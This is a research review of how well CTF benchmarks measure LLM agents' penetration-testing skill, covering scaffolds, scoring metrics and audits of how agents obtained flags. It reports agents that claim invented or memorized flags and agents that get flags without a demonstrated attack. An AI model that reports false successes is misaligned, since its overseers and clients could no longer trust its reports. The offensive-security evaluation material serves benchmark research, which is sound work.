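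The field has changed since the review's cut-off date in May 2025. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers up to June 2026 and describes a shift towards benchmarks with real CVEs or several computers. He, Dong and colleagues still think that CTF benchmarks may systematically overestimate how well agents would do in real engagements, because a CTF gives the agent a single preselected target and has no active defences. They infer this from how CTFs work, and parts of the interview study suggest otherwise.

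### Security researchers and security practitioners

A typical Jeopardy contest covers much more than penetration testing. Its "pwn" challenges involve memory errors in compiled programs, and its forensics challenges may hide a flag in a picture or in recorded network traffic. The text of Happe and Cito's review counts only the 19 web tasks among the NYU benchmark's 200 as specific to penetration testing, so an agent could fail all 19 and still score over 90%. A table in the review lists 26 tasks for the same benchmark, and the review doesn't explain the difference.

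Happe and Cito explain the mismatch by dividing the profession in two. Security researchers look for new kinds of attack or study one product for a long time, such as James Kettle, who spent years studying one class of web attack, HTTP request smuggling. Security practitioners work for clients on short assignments, perhaps with a different web application every week, and mostly look for misconfigurations, known flaws and new instances of familiar types of flaw. One interviewee said that nobody hunts for unknown flaws during an Active Directory assignment. Most penetration testers are practitioners. Reverse engineering and writing new exploits belong more to the researchers' job, and companies usually give forensics to other staff.

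Penetration testers' training has moved in the same direction. According to the review, OffSec's well-known OSCP certificate used to concentrate on writing exploits and now includes more web flaws and Active Directory.

The division is less strict than it sounds. Interviewees who tested OT systems often had to reverse-engineer private communication protocols, although they frequently ran out of time. Application testers look for new flaws in software that nobody has tested before, as players do in custom-made web challenges. Researchers can deal with much of the mismatch by reporting each category separately, so that a high score in cryptography doesn't hide a low one in web attacks.

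*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025), which collected write-ups from the website CTFtime, says that well-designed challenges cover most real-world security scenarios. *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 tasks from four competitions, makes a more cautious claim, that some challenges are toy puzzles while others accurately simulate professional hacking. Peng and colleagues report that the company XBOW paid several penetration-testing firms to create 104 original challenges about flaws typical of real tests.

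Another defence is that many CTF tasks contain real flaws. One group of researchers dismissed existing benchmarks as "toy problems" and built its own from CVEs. Happe and Cito reply that the NYU benchmark and Cybench also draw partly on CVEs, so the two kinds of benchmark are comparable. This is a fair answer to the charge that the flaws are artificial. It doesn't show that the tasks cover the right mix of subjects, because a real CVE in a program that testers rarely encounter is still a poor sample of their work.

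A set of challenges could also include everything testers do and still award most of its points for things they seldom do. Checking this would require classifying the skills in large samples of CTF write-ups and penetration-test reports, using the same scheme. The write-ups are public, but *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reports are mostly confidential, so studies of write-ups can supply only half of the comparison.

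### Challenges that always have a solution

CTF designers make sure that players can solve their challenges, usually by one intended path, although training machines such as Metasploitable 2 offer many. Deng and colleagues note that a real system may have no exploitable flaw, or may require a broad search to find one. An agent is always right to keep trying on a CTF, but doing so on a well-maintained server could use up the whole budget when it would have been more useful to report that it had tried certain attacks and found nothing. A benchmark in which every task has a solution can't measure whether an agent stops when it should.

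Researchers could test how an agent handles a target it can't exploit by adding a copy of each challenge with the vulnerability fixed. An agent that claims success on the fixed copy has made a false report, and the time it spends there shows how it handles a dead end.

The single path can also make a CTF harder than a real penetration test. Challenge designers try to close off every other way in, whereas mistakes build up in a company network over years. Two of the testers Happe and Cito interviewed said they often obtained a domain administrator's credentials in the first phase of an internal test, before the client had given them any account. An agent that struggles with a carefully built machine might do better on such a network.

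However, those testers didn't stop when they had the credentials. They made a note and tried other attacks until the agreed time was up, because the client also needed to know about the other routes. An agent on a practice machine usually stops at the last flag. CTF scores could therefore underestimate how often an agent would get into a real network and overestimate how many of the network's weaknesses it would find.

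### Single steps and chains

In an internal network test, each step usually builds on earlier ones. The tester might find a password in a shared folder, use it to log in as an employee, discover that the employee can manage the backup server, and find an administrator's credentials there. Happe and Cito describe real attacks as graphs, in which some steps depend on several earlier ones and different routes lead to the same computer. Testbeds often split such an attack into separate tasks so that researchers can analyse each step.

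Separate tasks are less realistic because each one gives the agent exactly what it needs. In the example, the instructions for the second task would include the employee's password. In a real network, the agent would have to remember a password it had seen an hour earlier, among thousands of lines of output, and think to try it. When Deng and colleagues read the logs of failed runs, they found that agents had discovered credentials early on but lost them by the time they could have used them.

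Small weaknesses also matter more in long chains. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 73% chance of completing a chain of three steps and a 35% chance of completing one of ten. Deng and colleagues put the typical XBOW task at one to three steps and a successful attack on GOAD at five to ten. The calculation is only a rough guide, since an agent can often retry a failed step or take another route.

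Whole-machine CTF challenges do require an agent to chain steps together, as Peng and colleagues note of the machines on Hack The Box and VulnHub. They say that results on separate puzzles can't support a claim that an agent can plan a complete attack. Results on single machines can support that claim to some extent, but single machines don't test lateral movement. They consider even the benchmarks with several computers too small to show how an agent would perform in a large company's network.

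The gap between CTF challenges and penetration testing matters most for assumed-breach tests, which are common in testers' work and consist mainly of moving between computers. Happe and Cito observe that CTF challenges often have no attack chains, or only chains within one machine. An agent's record on such challenges is weak evidence of how well it would do in an assumed-breach test.

Realistic tests make it harder to compare agents, though. He et al. report that environments with several computers or stages take so much work to build that there are few tasks, and that agents' success rates are often below 10%. If one agent completes one of ten scenarios and another completes none, nobody can say with confidence which is better. Hundreds of short challenges give a much clearer comparison, though of something narrower. Researchers can learn more from a long scenario by counting the steps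 an agent completed or the computers it took over, and single-step tasks still help show which step it can't do.

### Defenders, users and exploits that fail

A company may run endpoint detection and response, software that watches its computers for suspicious behaviour and can block an attacker. It also has employees who log in, open files and make mistakes. Happe and Cito argue that synthetic testbeds often leave out both the defences and the users. The missing defences make the agent's job easier, but some attacks won't work without users. In a pass-the-hash attack, for example, the attacker reuses a stored form of someone's password, and there may be none to reuse if nobody has logged in to the computer the attacker controls.

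The interviews suggest that the lack of defenders in CTFs matters less for some kinds of test than for others. Happe and Cito found that in web tests and external scans, clients commonly turn off firewalls or request limits so that testers can work faster. Many clients also supply accounts and describe the technology they use. Interviewees defended such shortcuts by saying that getting past antivirus software took "time not skill". A CTF with no defenders could therefore be a reasonable substitute for an application test, but it is a bad one for red-teaming, where testers always have to avoid detection and the client wants to see how its defenders respond.

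Interviewees said some automated attacks, including EternalBlue, which is prone to crashing its target, were too conspicuous or unstable for the early phases of an internal test. If an exploit crashes a server, the tester can no longer carry out any later step that depends on that server. Human testers weigh this risk before running the exploit.

How much a crash matters depends on the assignment. Clients often provide a separate copy of an application for testing, and testers are allowed to break it. Internal network tests run on systems that employees are using. In operational technology (OT), a mistake could be catastrophic, so testers usually agree on each scenario with the client and carry it out by hand, often during a planned shutdown.

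Researchers have good reason to prefer reliable exploits, because they want reproducible results. If an agent always picks the right exploit, but the exploit works only one time in three and the agent gets one attempt per run, it has about a 13% chance of failing five runs in a row. Five runs was the median in the review, so a capable agent could look like a complete failure in an experiment of ordinary size. Unstable exploits make a benchmark more realistic only if researchers can do many more runs.

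### The client, the report and the flag

A penetration tester has to stay within the scope, deal with the client and write down the results, whereas a CTF player may normally attack anything at the address given and has nobody to report to. Happe and Cito's interviewees could ask the client when they were unsure, but tried not to because it took time. They also worried about missing a flaw that somebody would later exploit, particularly when the data were sensitive, such as health records. To guard against this, they used checklists, automated scans and second opinions from colleagues.

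An experiment can leave all of this out and still measure technical skill. Deng and colleagues interpret their own benchmark results as measurements of particular technical abilities that don't predict overall effectiveness in the real world. That is a sound reading of a CTF score, but it omits most of what a company would want to know before hiring an agent.

Penetration testers also have to verify their findings, which CTF challenges make unnecessary because the flag reliably confirms success. In a hypothetical example, an agent tests a company's customer portal and reports 20 findings, of which 9 are valid and 11 are false. An employee needs half an hour to check each finding. Because she doesn't know which are false, she has to check all 20, and she spends five and a half of the ten hours on problems that don't exist. The portal may also have flaws that the agent missed, which she can't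 tell from the report.

The same agent now plays a CTF that allows unlimited guesses. It submits 20 strings, and the last one is the flag. The scoring program immediately rejects the first 19, so nobody has to look at them, and the agent gets full marks. The agent also learns from each rejection that it should carry on, and from the acceptance that it has finished. On the portal, it would have had to work out both for itself.

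Human testers also find it difficult to tell whether a server's response reveals a flaw. Interviewees described getting data back from a request that the server should have refused, without being able to tell whose data it was. An error message could indicate a flaw, a filter working correctly or an ordinary bug. Some injection flaws show up only as a delay in the server's reply, which a slow network can also cause.

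There is evidence that agents need a CTF's scoring program to catch their false successes. Peng and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 open-source agents reported an invented flag on at least one challenge. Some had mistaken encoded text for the flag. Switching to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, both current in early 2026, didn't eliminate the problem. In a CTF, the scoring program rejects the wrong flag and the agent fails the challenge. In a client's network, the agent might report success and stop testing. Measuring how many false findings agents produce on live systems would require tests on those systems.

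Some real findings are almost as easy to check as a flag. A tester who controls a domain controller can prove it in a minute, and exploiting a flaw is often the best way to prove that it is exploitable. Flags represent these findings quite well, but they are much less like the authorisation flaws that took up most of the web testers' time, because confirming those requires someone to decide what the system should have allowed.

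### From human learners to agents

The main argument for CTFs as a measure of penetration testing is that people transfer skills from one to the other. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) offers a possible explanation. Industry studies indicate that more than 90% of Global Fortune 1000 companies use Active Directory as their main system for managing access, so testers keep meeting the same mistakes and can reuse what they learned elsewhere. Much of the work is therefore pattern recognition, which LLMs are good at. The paper presents this as speculation, based partly on one author's 13 years as a penetration tester.

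The evidence that CTF skills transfer to professional work is thinner than the number of citations suggests. That paper relies on the same twelve interviews, and the 2025 review cites them along with two papers on CTFs in teaching. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a literature review on CTFs in schools, reports that picoCTF players learned techniques usually taught at university, such as forging the cookies that a website uses to recognise its visitors. It also says that CTF skills carry over to professional settings, but forging a cookie in picoCTF doesn't show that a pupil can do it in a client's network. *CTF for education* (2026) concludes that no single CTF or platform can teach everything a person needs to know about cybersecurity, and calls for research on how well the different formats teach.

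Even strong evidence that people's CTF skills transfer to penetration testing wouldn't show that agents' skills do. The tester who remembered systems from CTFs was applying old knowledge to a new client, whereas an agent that recognises a VulnHub machine may only be repeating a write-up of that machine. People also use CTFs as training, which the interviewees said had helped them. Researchers use CTFs to evaluate agents, so they need to know whether agents with higher scores also do better in penetration tests. The interview study didn't compare anyone's CTF results with the quality of their work.

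Reviews of how researchers designed their tests can show that an experiment left out defenders or attack chains, but not how much the omission changed the score. To measure that, researchers have to run the same agents on both CTF challenges and realistic networks and see whether the ranking stays the same. Deng and colleagues ran one such comparison using GPT-5. The agent PentestAgent solved the most XBOW web tasks, 49% against 43% for Cochise, an agent built for Active Directory. On GOAD, a network of five computers, Cochise took over two and PentestAgent only one.

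## Experiments that run agents on the platforms' challenges

Deng and colleagues are among the few researchers who have tested the same agents on both CTF challenges and a simulated network. Most experiments use one kind of target, and each has its own models, limits and definition of success, so the scores are hard to interpret without those details.

### The early experiments, 2023 to 2024

The developers of PentestGPT tested it on 13 targets from Hack The Box and VulnHub, which they divided into 182 sub-tasks. The software kept a tree of tasks and suggested what to do next. *PentestAgent* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that a person still had to decide which branch to follow. An experienced person would choose better branches, so the results reflect the operator's skill as well as the model's.

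InterCode-CTF largely removed people from the experiment, because a program can run and score all 100 of its picoCTF puzzles. It has no difficulty ratings or hints. Isozaki and colleagues returned to whole machines. According to Peng and colleagues, their benchmark has 13 VulnHub machines with 152 sub-tasks at three levels of difficulty. The sub-tasks cover reconnaissance, general techniques, exploitation and privilege escalation.

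Muzsai and colleagues tested the HackSynth agent with eight models and no human help. The agent had 20 steps for each puzzle, and in each step it ran one command and then updated a summary of its findings. GPT-4o solved the most, with 41 of the 120 picoCTF puzzles (34%) and 32 of the 80 OverTheWire levels (40%). Llama-3.1-70B, which researchers can run on their own computers, solved 27 picoCTF puzzles and 23 OverTheWire levels.

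Which model solved more puzzles depended on the step limit. Llama-3.1-70B was ahead of GPT-4o after three steps, but GPT-4o made better use of the later steps and overtook it. The weakest models tended to keep trying one approach that didn't work, so extra steps hardly helped them.

Muzsai and colleagues chose HackSynth's settings by running two small models on the same benchmarks they used for the final scores. Those scores may therefore be slightly higher than the agent would get on new puzzles.

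Cybench has 40 challenges, some of them from Hack The Box. It uses competitions from 2022 to 2024 to reduce the chance that models had seen the challenges in training. It also records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in the original contest. This time measures difficulty more objectively than a challenge author's label of "easy" or "hard", although it depends on how good the competing teams were. Cybench divides each challenge into sub-tasks, so researchers can see how far an agent got.

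### Complete success, partial progress and guided steps

Binary success is the usual yes-or-no score for whether the agent reached the final goal. Sub-task progress is the share of intermediate steps the agent completed. For example, the benchmark AutoPenBench has a progress rate between zero and one, based on the milestones the agent passes.

Researchers can also guide the agent by giving it the sub-tasks one at a time. If it fails one, they can supply the correct answer and let it continue. A guided score measures whether the agent can do each step once the earlier ones are solved, but not whether it would have known which step to take or got that far alone.

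Hints are a milder form of guidance. Scores on picoCTF with and without hints measure somewhat different abilities, even on the same puzzles.

Shen and colleagues' experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters. They ran their agent, PentestAgent, on 11 Hack The Box machines, of which nine were easy, one medium and one hard. They divided each attack into three stages:

- **Information gathering:** the agent identifies the application it has to attack.
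- **Vulnerability analysis:** it finds an exploit that works against that application, which the researchers checked by hand.
- **Exploitation:** it runs the exploit successfully without help.

On the easy machine Sau, PentestAgent identified the application and found a working exploit but couldn't run it successfully. It had completed two of the three stages, or 67%, but its binary score was zero. In a real penetration test, those two stages would have been of some use because the tester could have given the client a specific flaw to investigate, though without proof that an attacker could use it.

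PentestAgent got into six of the 11 machines, all of them easy. Shen and colleagues counted access to a machine as success, even without administrator rights. If they had required a complete takeover, they might have recorded fewer successes from the same runs.

The researchers also tested PentestGPT on these machines, using GPT-3.5 for both systems. The stage results in the paper's appendix add up as follows:

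| System | Machines with all three stages completed | Stages completed |
|---|---|---|
| PentestAgent | 6 of 11 (55%) | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| PentestGPT | 2 of 11 (18%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |

PentestAgent did three times as well as PentestGPT by one measure and less than twice as well by the other. Both measures are correct, but the apparent size of the gap depends on which one is reported.

Shen and colleagues judged each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, so the stage results also include guidance. On three machines, including the medium one and the hard one, PentestAgent failed to identify the application but completed the other two stages. It therefore succeeded at exploitation on nine of the 11 machines with guidance, but got into only six by itself.

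Counting sub-tasks also has problems. An ordinary scan may earn as much credit as the exploit that gets the agent into the machine. Researchers usually derive the sub-tasks from a known solution, so an agent that finds a different route could capture the flag while missing several of them.

### Sub-task results on 14 targets

In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) used much smaller steps. Their ten targets from Hack The Box, three from VulnHub and one Metasploitable machine had 8 to 22 sub-tasks each, 204 in total. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as chat agents. They also tested three multi-component scaffolds, PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, all using GPT-4. People could intervene during the attacks, and the researchers counted how often they did.

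The table gives the percentage of sub-tasks completed in each category. The averages and the totals for interventions are calculated from the paper's detailed results.

| Category | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 100 | 100 | 63 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Guessing and cracking passwords | 57 | 57 | 29 | 29 | 71 | 60 |
| Exploiting known flaws | 70 | 40 | 23 | 25 | 45 | 80 |
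| Post-exploitation | 82 | 55 | 36 | 45 | 64 | 73 |
| Intercepting network traffic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Web attacks | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Active Directory | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the seven categories | 72.7 | 64.6 | 35.9 | 46.3 | 68.6 | 73.3 |
| Overall rate given in the paper | 72.7 | 64.6 | 35.9 | 25.9 | 41.2 | 52.1 |
| Human interventions | 23 | 29 | 27 | 49 | 34 | 5 |

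The overall rates for the three chat agents match their category averages. The overall rates for the three scaffolds are 20 to 27 points below their category averages. It is unclear why, though the overall rates may come from separate runs or a different way of counting. This affects the main comparison, because PenHeal ranks first by category average but third by the paper's overall rate. The claim that GPT-4 did better alone than in any of these scaffolds therefore needs more support.

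Five of the six systems scored 100% on Active Directory, which company networks depend on. The sub-tasks in this category focused on decrypting a password stored in one kind of configuration file. A tester might do that during an internal network test, but it is only a small part of taking over a domain.

None of the systems intercepted network traffic, which required them to react to events as they happened. This category had only one kind of sub-task, capturing a password as it crossed the network, but it counts as much in the average as all the reconnaissance sub-tasks combined. An agent that failed only this category would score 86%.

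PenHeal and GPT-4 had almost the same average completion rate, but people intervened five times with PenHeal and 23 times with GPT-4. A company that wants to save its testers' time would probably prefer PenHeal.

### Repeated runs and missing tools on web challenges

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, tested some developers' claims that their agents solve CTF challenges almost as well as people do. They ran agents on 30 of XBOW's web challenges (10 easy, 16 medium and four hard). XBOW had not published official solutions, so the researchers first solved all 30 by hand. The agents received only the address of each website and had up to 50 steps to find the flag.

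The researchers built three scaffolds. The simplest had only an executor, which chose and ran the commands. Another added an evaluator that checked the reason for each command and could send it back up to three times. The most complex also had a planner, which explored the website and wrote a plan before the executor started. Each scaffold attempted every challenge three times with GPT-5.

| Scaffold | Solved at least once | Average solved per run | Solved all three times | Average cost per challenge |
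|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 of 30 | 15.0 | 12 | $0.90 |
| Executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 16.7 | 14 | $0.64 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | 19 of 30 | 17.7 | 16 | $0.59 |

The simplest scaffold scored 63% if a challenge counts as solved when at least one of three runs succeeds, 50% when averaged across runs, and 40% if every run must succeed. Someone who can run an agent repeatedly and check the result may care most about the first figure, while someone who has only one attempt needs the average.

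Researchers often use pass@k, the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* independent attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt has a 49% chance with three attempts and 67% with five. Because extra attempts raise the score without making the agent any better at the puzzle, a paper that gives pass@5 should also give pass@1.

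Bouchari and colleagues also ran Claude Code, a general programming agent, with Claude Opus 4.5. It also solved 19 challenges, and they describe its performance as comparable to their scaffolds'. Claude Code had only one attempt at each challenge, because the researchers kept reaching its usage limit, so its 19 should be compared with the scaffolds' averages of 15.0 to 17.7. That puts it slightly ahead, but with only one run, its lead over the most complex scaffold could easily be luck.

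All the systems stopped at 19 solved challenges and failed in the same categories. The researchers conclude that this suggests fundamental limits in how LLMs reason about security, but their own analysis points to a missing tool as the cause of some failures. With the planner, the agent identified the flaw in 23 challenges but failed to exploit four of them. Three of the four involved cross-site scripting, an attack in which a website runs the attacker's code in a visitor's browser, and the agents had no browser. A human tester would have had one, so these failures show little about the models' reasoning.

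In seven challenges, the agent never identified the flaw, and a lack of tools explains these failures less well. The agents were especially bad at finding flaws in business logic, where every part of a website works but a user can do something the company never intended. They looked for injections and misconfigurations instead of working out what the site was supposed to do. This weakness matters in real penetration testing because web testers spend much of their time deciding what users should be allowed to do.

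A run can also fail only because it reaches the step limit. In one run, the agent discovered at step 9 that it could open other customers' orders. It then spent six steps on unrelated guesses before returning to the flaw, and found the flag at step 22. Under HackSynth's 20-step limit, that run would have scored zero. Successful runs averaged only about 11 steps, though, so a limit above 50 would probably have added few successes except in attacks that need a long series of requests.

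### How much the scaffold matters

Bouchari and colleagues' experiment also separates the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. With the simplest scaffold, GPT-4.1 solved nine challenges and GPT-5 solved 19. Adding a planner and an evaluator to GPT-5 didn't increase the number of challenges it solved at least once. It made the agent more consistent and reduced the average cost by about a third, but each run took almost three times as long.

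Peng and colleagues compared their 13 hacking agents and two general programming agents on XBOW challenges, running them all on the same model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.2. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs from these and related tests. Complicated designs did not consistently do better than simple ones. Three agents with a single component ranked in the top six on easy and medium challenges. The programming agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 with only simple instructions, more than most of the hacking agents.

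When Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six agents, three of them improved considerably. Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57, and LuaN1aoAgent's from 83 to 90. In the logs, the agents had often retrieved information that didn't fit the target and been misled by it. The knowledge bases helped reliably only when they contained tested exploits for particular flaws.

Huang and colleagues found large improvements from additions to their scaffolds. A component that revised the plan after a failure increased AutoAttacker's completion rate from 25.9% to 53.0%, and PenHeal's from 52.1% to 72.4%. These gains are measured from the lower of each scaffold's two baselines in the table above, which remain unexplained. The gap between each scaffold's baselines is larger than all but one of the improvements in the study, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact size of the improvements.

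The experiments also differ on what agents find hardest. In Bouchari and colleagues' experiment, it was recognising the flaw. Once the agent with the planner recognised it, the agent solved 19 of 23 challenges. Peng and colleagues found the opposite when the target had a known CVE. In about 57% of their samples, the agent identified the right CVE but couldn't build a working attack. The results may differ because the models did, or because a known CVE may be easier to recognise than a flaw in custom software. Advice to improve an agent's planning or its exploits should therefore specify the model and the kind of target.

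Because the scaffold affects results, it is also risky to treat a developer's own test as the limit of a model's ability. Muzsai and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better in HackSynth than they had expected from OpenAI's system card, its published report on the model. OpenAI had used different challenges and a different scaffold, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

### Saturated and discarded tests

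A benchmark is saturated when the best agents solve nearly all of it. It can still identify weak agents, but it can't show whether a new model is better than the previous one. Score differences between the best agents may then depend on one or two faulty tasks.

Scores from 2024 on picoCTF, OverTheWire or Cybench are a poor guide to what the best current agents could do, and so to whether those benchmarks are now saturated. HackSynth's 34% on picoCTF, for example, came from GPT-4o. OpenAI released both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in 2025, yet GPT-5 solved more than twice as many XBOW challenges with the same simple scaffold. Developers have released stronger models since.

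Systems can reach the top score in some categories of a test before they do so on the whole test. Four of the six systems that Huang and colleagues tested scored 100% in both reconnaissance and web attacks. Shen and colleagues compared four models on a small set of targets, and all four completed every vulnerability analysis. Such categories raise every system's average without distinguishing between the best systems. Researchers can report these categories separately and add harder tasks.

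A plateau below 100% is harder to interpret. If every new agent had solved 19 of Bouchari and colleagues' 30 challenges, a reader might think that LLMs could not solve the other 11. Giving the agents a browser would be a simple way to check whether some of those 11 were solvable.

Researchers also discard targets because too many solutions are public. Peng and colleagues report that the developers of CHECKMATE, another hacking agent, excluded Hack The Box for this reason. PentestAgent's successes call for similar caution because it searches online for exploits, and Legacy, one of the machines it got into, has a Windows flaw from 2008.

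### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

The main experiments differ in almost every condition that affects a score:

| Experiment | Targets | Models | Help, limits and runs | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muzsai and colleagues | 120 picoCTF puzzles and 80 OverTheWire levels | Eight, including GPT-4o | No human help; 20 steps | Flag | GPT-4o: 34% and 40% |
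| Shen and colleagues | 11 Hack The Box machines | GPT-3.5 in the comparison with PentestGPT | No human help for a complete attack; repeated tries at an exploit | Access to the machine | PentestAgent: 55% |
| Huang and colleagues | 14 machines and challenges | GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 to 49 human interventions per system | Each sub-task | GPT-4 alone: 73% |
| Bouchari and colleagues | 30 XBOW web challenges | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | No human help; 50 steps; three runs, or one for Claude Code | Flag | GPT-5 and Claude Code: 63% |
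| Peng and colleagues | XBOW web challenges | Mainly DeepSeek-Chat v3.2 | Same conditions for all agents | Score based on the challenges | Kimi CLI: 72; Claude Code: 69 |

GPT-4's 73% and GPT-5's 63% do not show which model is the better hacker, because GPT-4 earned credit for individual steps and had human help, while GPT-5 had to complete each attack alone. The two models also faced different targets.

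The same system can get very different scores in different studies. PentestGPT got into 18% of the machines in Shen and colleagues' comparison, while Huang and colleagues' results give two figures for it, 41% and 69%. Shen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Huang and colleagues used GPT-4, and the two studies measured success differently.

PentestGPT's results may also have depended on who operated it. Shen and colleagues had a doctoral student use it on Hack The Box and an undergraduate with little experience use it on ten targets from Vulhub. Vulhub is a collection of containers, separate from the similarly named VulnHub. In the undergraduate's tests, PentestGPT completed 10% of the information-gathering stages, compared with 80% for PentestAgent. An experienced tester might have got much better results with PentestGPT.

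Agents with the same name may also be different software in different studies. Huang and colleagues used the public version of PentestGPT but rebuilt AutoAttacker and PenHeal from their published descriptions. If AutoAttacker did badly, the cause could be the original design or the rebuilt version.

Small samples add more uncertainty. If Shen and colleagues' 11 machines were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for PentestAgent's success rate would run from about 28% to 79%. For 19 successes in 30 challenges, it would run from about 46% to 78%. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between the two rates could be due to chance, even if every other condition were the same. Some experiments are even smaller, such as RefPentester's, which used a single Hack The Box machine.

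Survey tables can introduce mistakes. Peng and colleagues' table lists 100 tasks for Cybench, which has 40, and six environments for Isozaki and colleagues' benchmark, although their own text gives 13. Success rates calculated from those totals would be wrong.

Comparisons within one study are much more reliable, especially if the researchers change only one thing at a time. Peng and colleagues come closest to a fair ranking of scaffolds because they tested them all on the same challenges with the same model. Their ranking applies mainly to web challenges and DeepSeek-Chat v3.2. When they tried other models in the same scaffold, the models planned and chose tools differently, so a scaffold that does badly with DeepSeek might do well with another model.

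## Audits of how agents obtained their flags

A correct flag doesn't show how the agent obtained it, so researchers have to check the log of the run. Because logs are long, researchers usually have language models do most of the reading and people check the results.

### How CTF-ABACUS traces a flag

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, built CTF-ABACUS, a tool for such audits. They tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 challenges from four benchmarks: InterCode-CTF, Cybench, the small benchmark CTFTiny and a collection of Hack The Box tasks. Every model used the same scaffold, D-CIPHER, in which a planner gives jobs to executors. An attempt counted as a failure once it had cost more than $3. The tests produced 1,435 attempts to audit.

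CTF-ABACUS processes each log in five steps:

1. It puts the actions of the planner and the executors into one sequence. Each entry pairs a command with the output that came back.
2. A language model labels each entry with a PTES phase, such as intelligence gathering or exploitation, and with the technique the agent used.
3. The model looks for the first entry in which the agent really exploited the target. It has no official solution to compare with, so it has to judge this from the log.
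4. The software finds where the flag first appears: in output from the target, in material from elsewhere or only in the agent's reasoning.
5. The software combines the two events into a verdict. If the flag came from the target after an exploit, the solve is execution-backed, meaning that the log shows the attack that produced it. If the flag came from the target without an exploit, the verdict is "undemonstrated exploit". A flag from elsewhere counts as looked up, and people decide about any flag that appeared only in the agent's reasoning.

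Suppose an agent breaks into a shop's website at step 9 and sees the flag at step 11. An audit would classify that solve as "execution-backed". If the flag had already appeared at step 3, when the agent listed the files in a public folder, the audit would classify the solve as an "undemonstrated exploit". An ordinary scoring program would give both runs full marks.

Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the logs separately, so that the results wouldn't depend on a single judge that might favour models from its own family. Security researchers then judged a sample of 92 runs without seeing the tool's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the execution-backed verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts. That is good agreement for a task that requires so much judgement, though the sample is small.

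### What the audit found

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The table shows how they obtained these flags, according to the Claude judge and the human check. The numbers in the first and last rows are calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| Correct reasoning, confirmed by people | 115 | 10.9% |
| Flag exposed by the challenge | 151 | 14.3% |
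| Remembered from training or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

If the human reviewers were right wherever they disagreed with the tool, and the same disagreement rates held across all flags, about 50 of the 770 execution-backed solves would no longer count as execution-backed, and about 20 of the 151 exposed flags would. The execution-backed share would then be about 70%, so errors of this size would hardly change the overall result.

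The share varied much more between benchmarks, from 62% to 87%. The next table gives medians across the six models, using the Claude judge. Its last column is the product of the other two and estimates how many challenges an agent solved by an attack.

| Benchmark | Flags recovered | Execution-backed share of those flags | Rough execution-backed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box tasks | 87% | 81% | 70% |
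| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 74% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 51% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 22% |

On the Hack The Box tasks, the median flag recovery rate is 87%. Multiplying it by the median share of recoveries backed by execution gives a score of about 70% for demonstrated attacks. This estimate is rough, because the model with the median recovery rate may not be the one with the median execution-backed share. Hack The Box has the highest recovery rate, but CTFTiny has the highest estimated score for demonstrated attacks.

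Cybench had the lowest recovery rate and the largest share of flags obtained without an attack or valid reasoning (31%). A correct flag on a harder challenge is therefore not necessarily better evidence of skill.

When Milner and colleagues counted only execution-backed solves, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. These figures are almost certainly percentage points, because 27.1% of the flags recovered across all models had no observed attack behind them, so the models can't all have lost less than 23% of their solves. On that reading, a model with a headline score of 75% would drop to between 52% and 58%.

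The stricter count also changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the headline and stricter rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.60 overall, 0.88 on Cybench and -0.06 on the Hack The Box tasks. Taken at face value, the last figure means that ranking models by flags on the Hack The Box tasks gave no useful information about which model was best at demonstrated attacks.

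However, six models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval around -0.06 runs from about -0.8 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The models also lost similar amounts, and the choice of model explained almost none of the difference between runs. The changes in rank probably came mostly from models whose scores were already close. The evidence that flag counts inflate scores is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rank the models incorrectly.

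### Flags without an attack, and attacks without much skill

An agent that never attacked anything may still have solved the challenge. In a simple cryptography puzzle with no target to break into, the task description may contain the whole encrypted message, and a capable model can decode it in its reasoning without running any commands.

Reviewers examined the 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning. They judged that 115 were correctly derived, nine were memorized from training, one was leaked, one was guessed and one was unclear. Counting the derived flags as solutions raises the supported share from 72.9% to 83.8%. The higher figure is a fairer measure of skill at solving puzzles, but the lower one is better evidence that an agent can attack a running system. Reviewers may mistake memorized flags for derived ones, because a model that has memorized an answer can write a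 plausible explanation for it afterwards.

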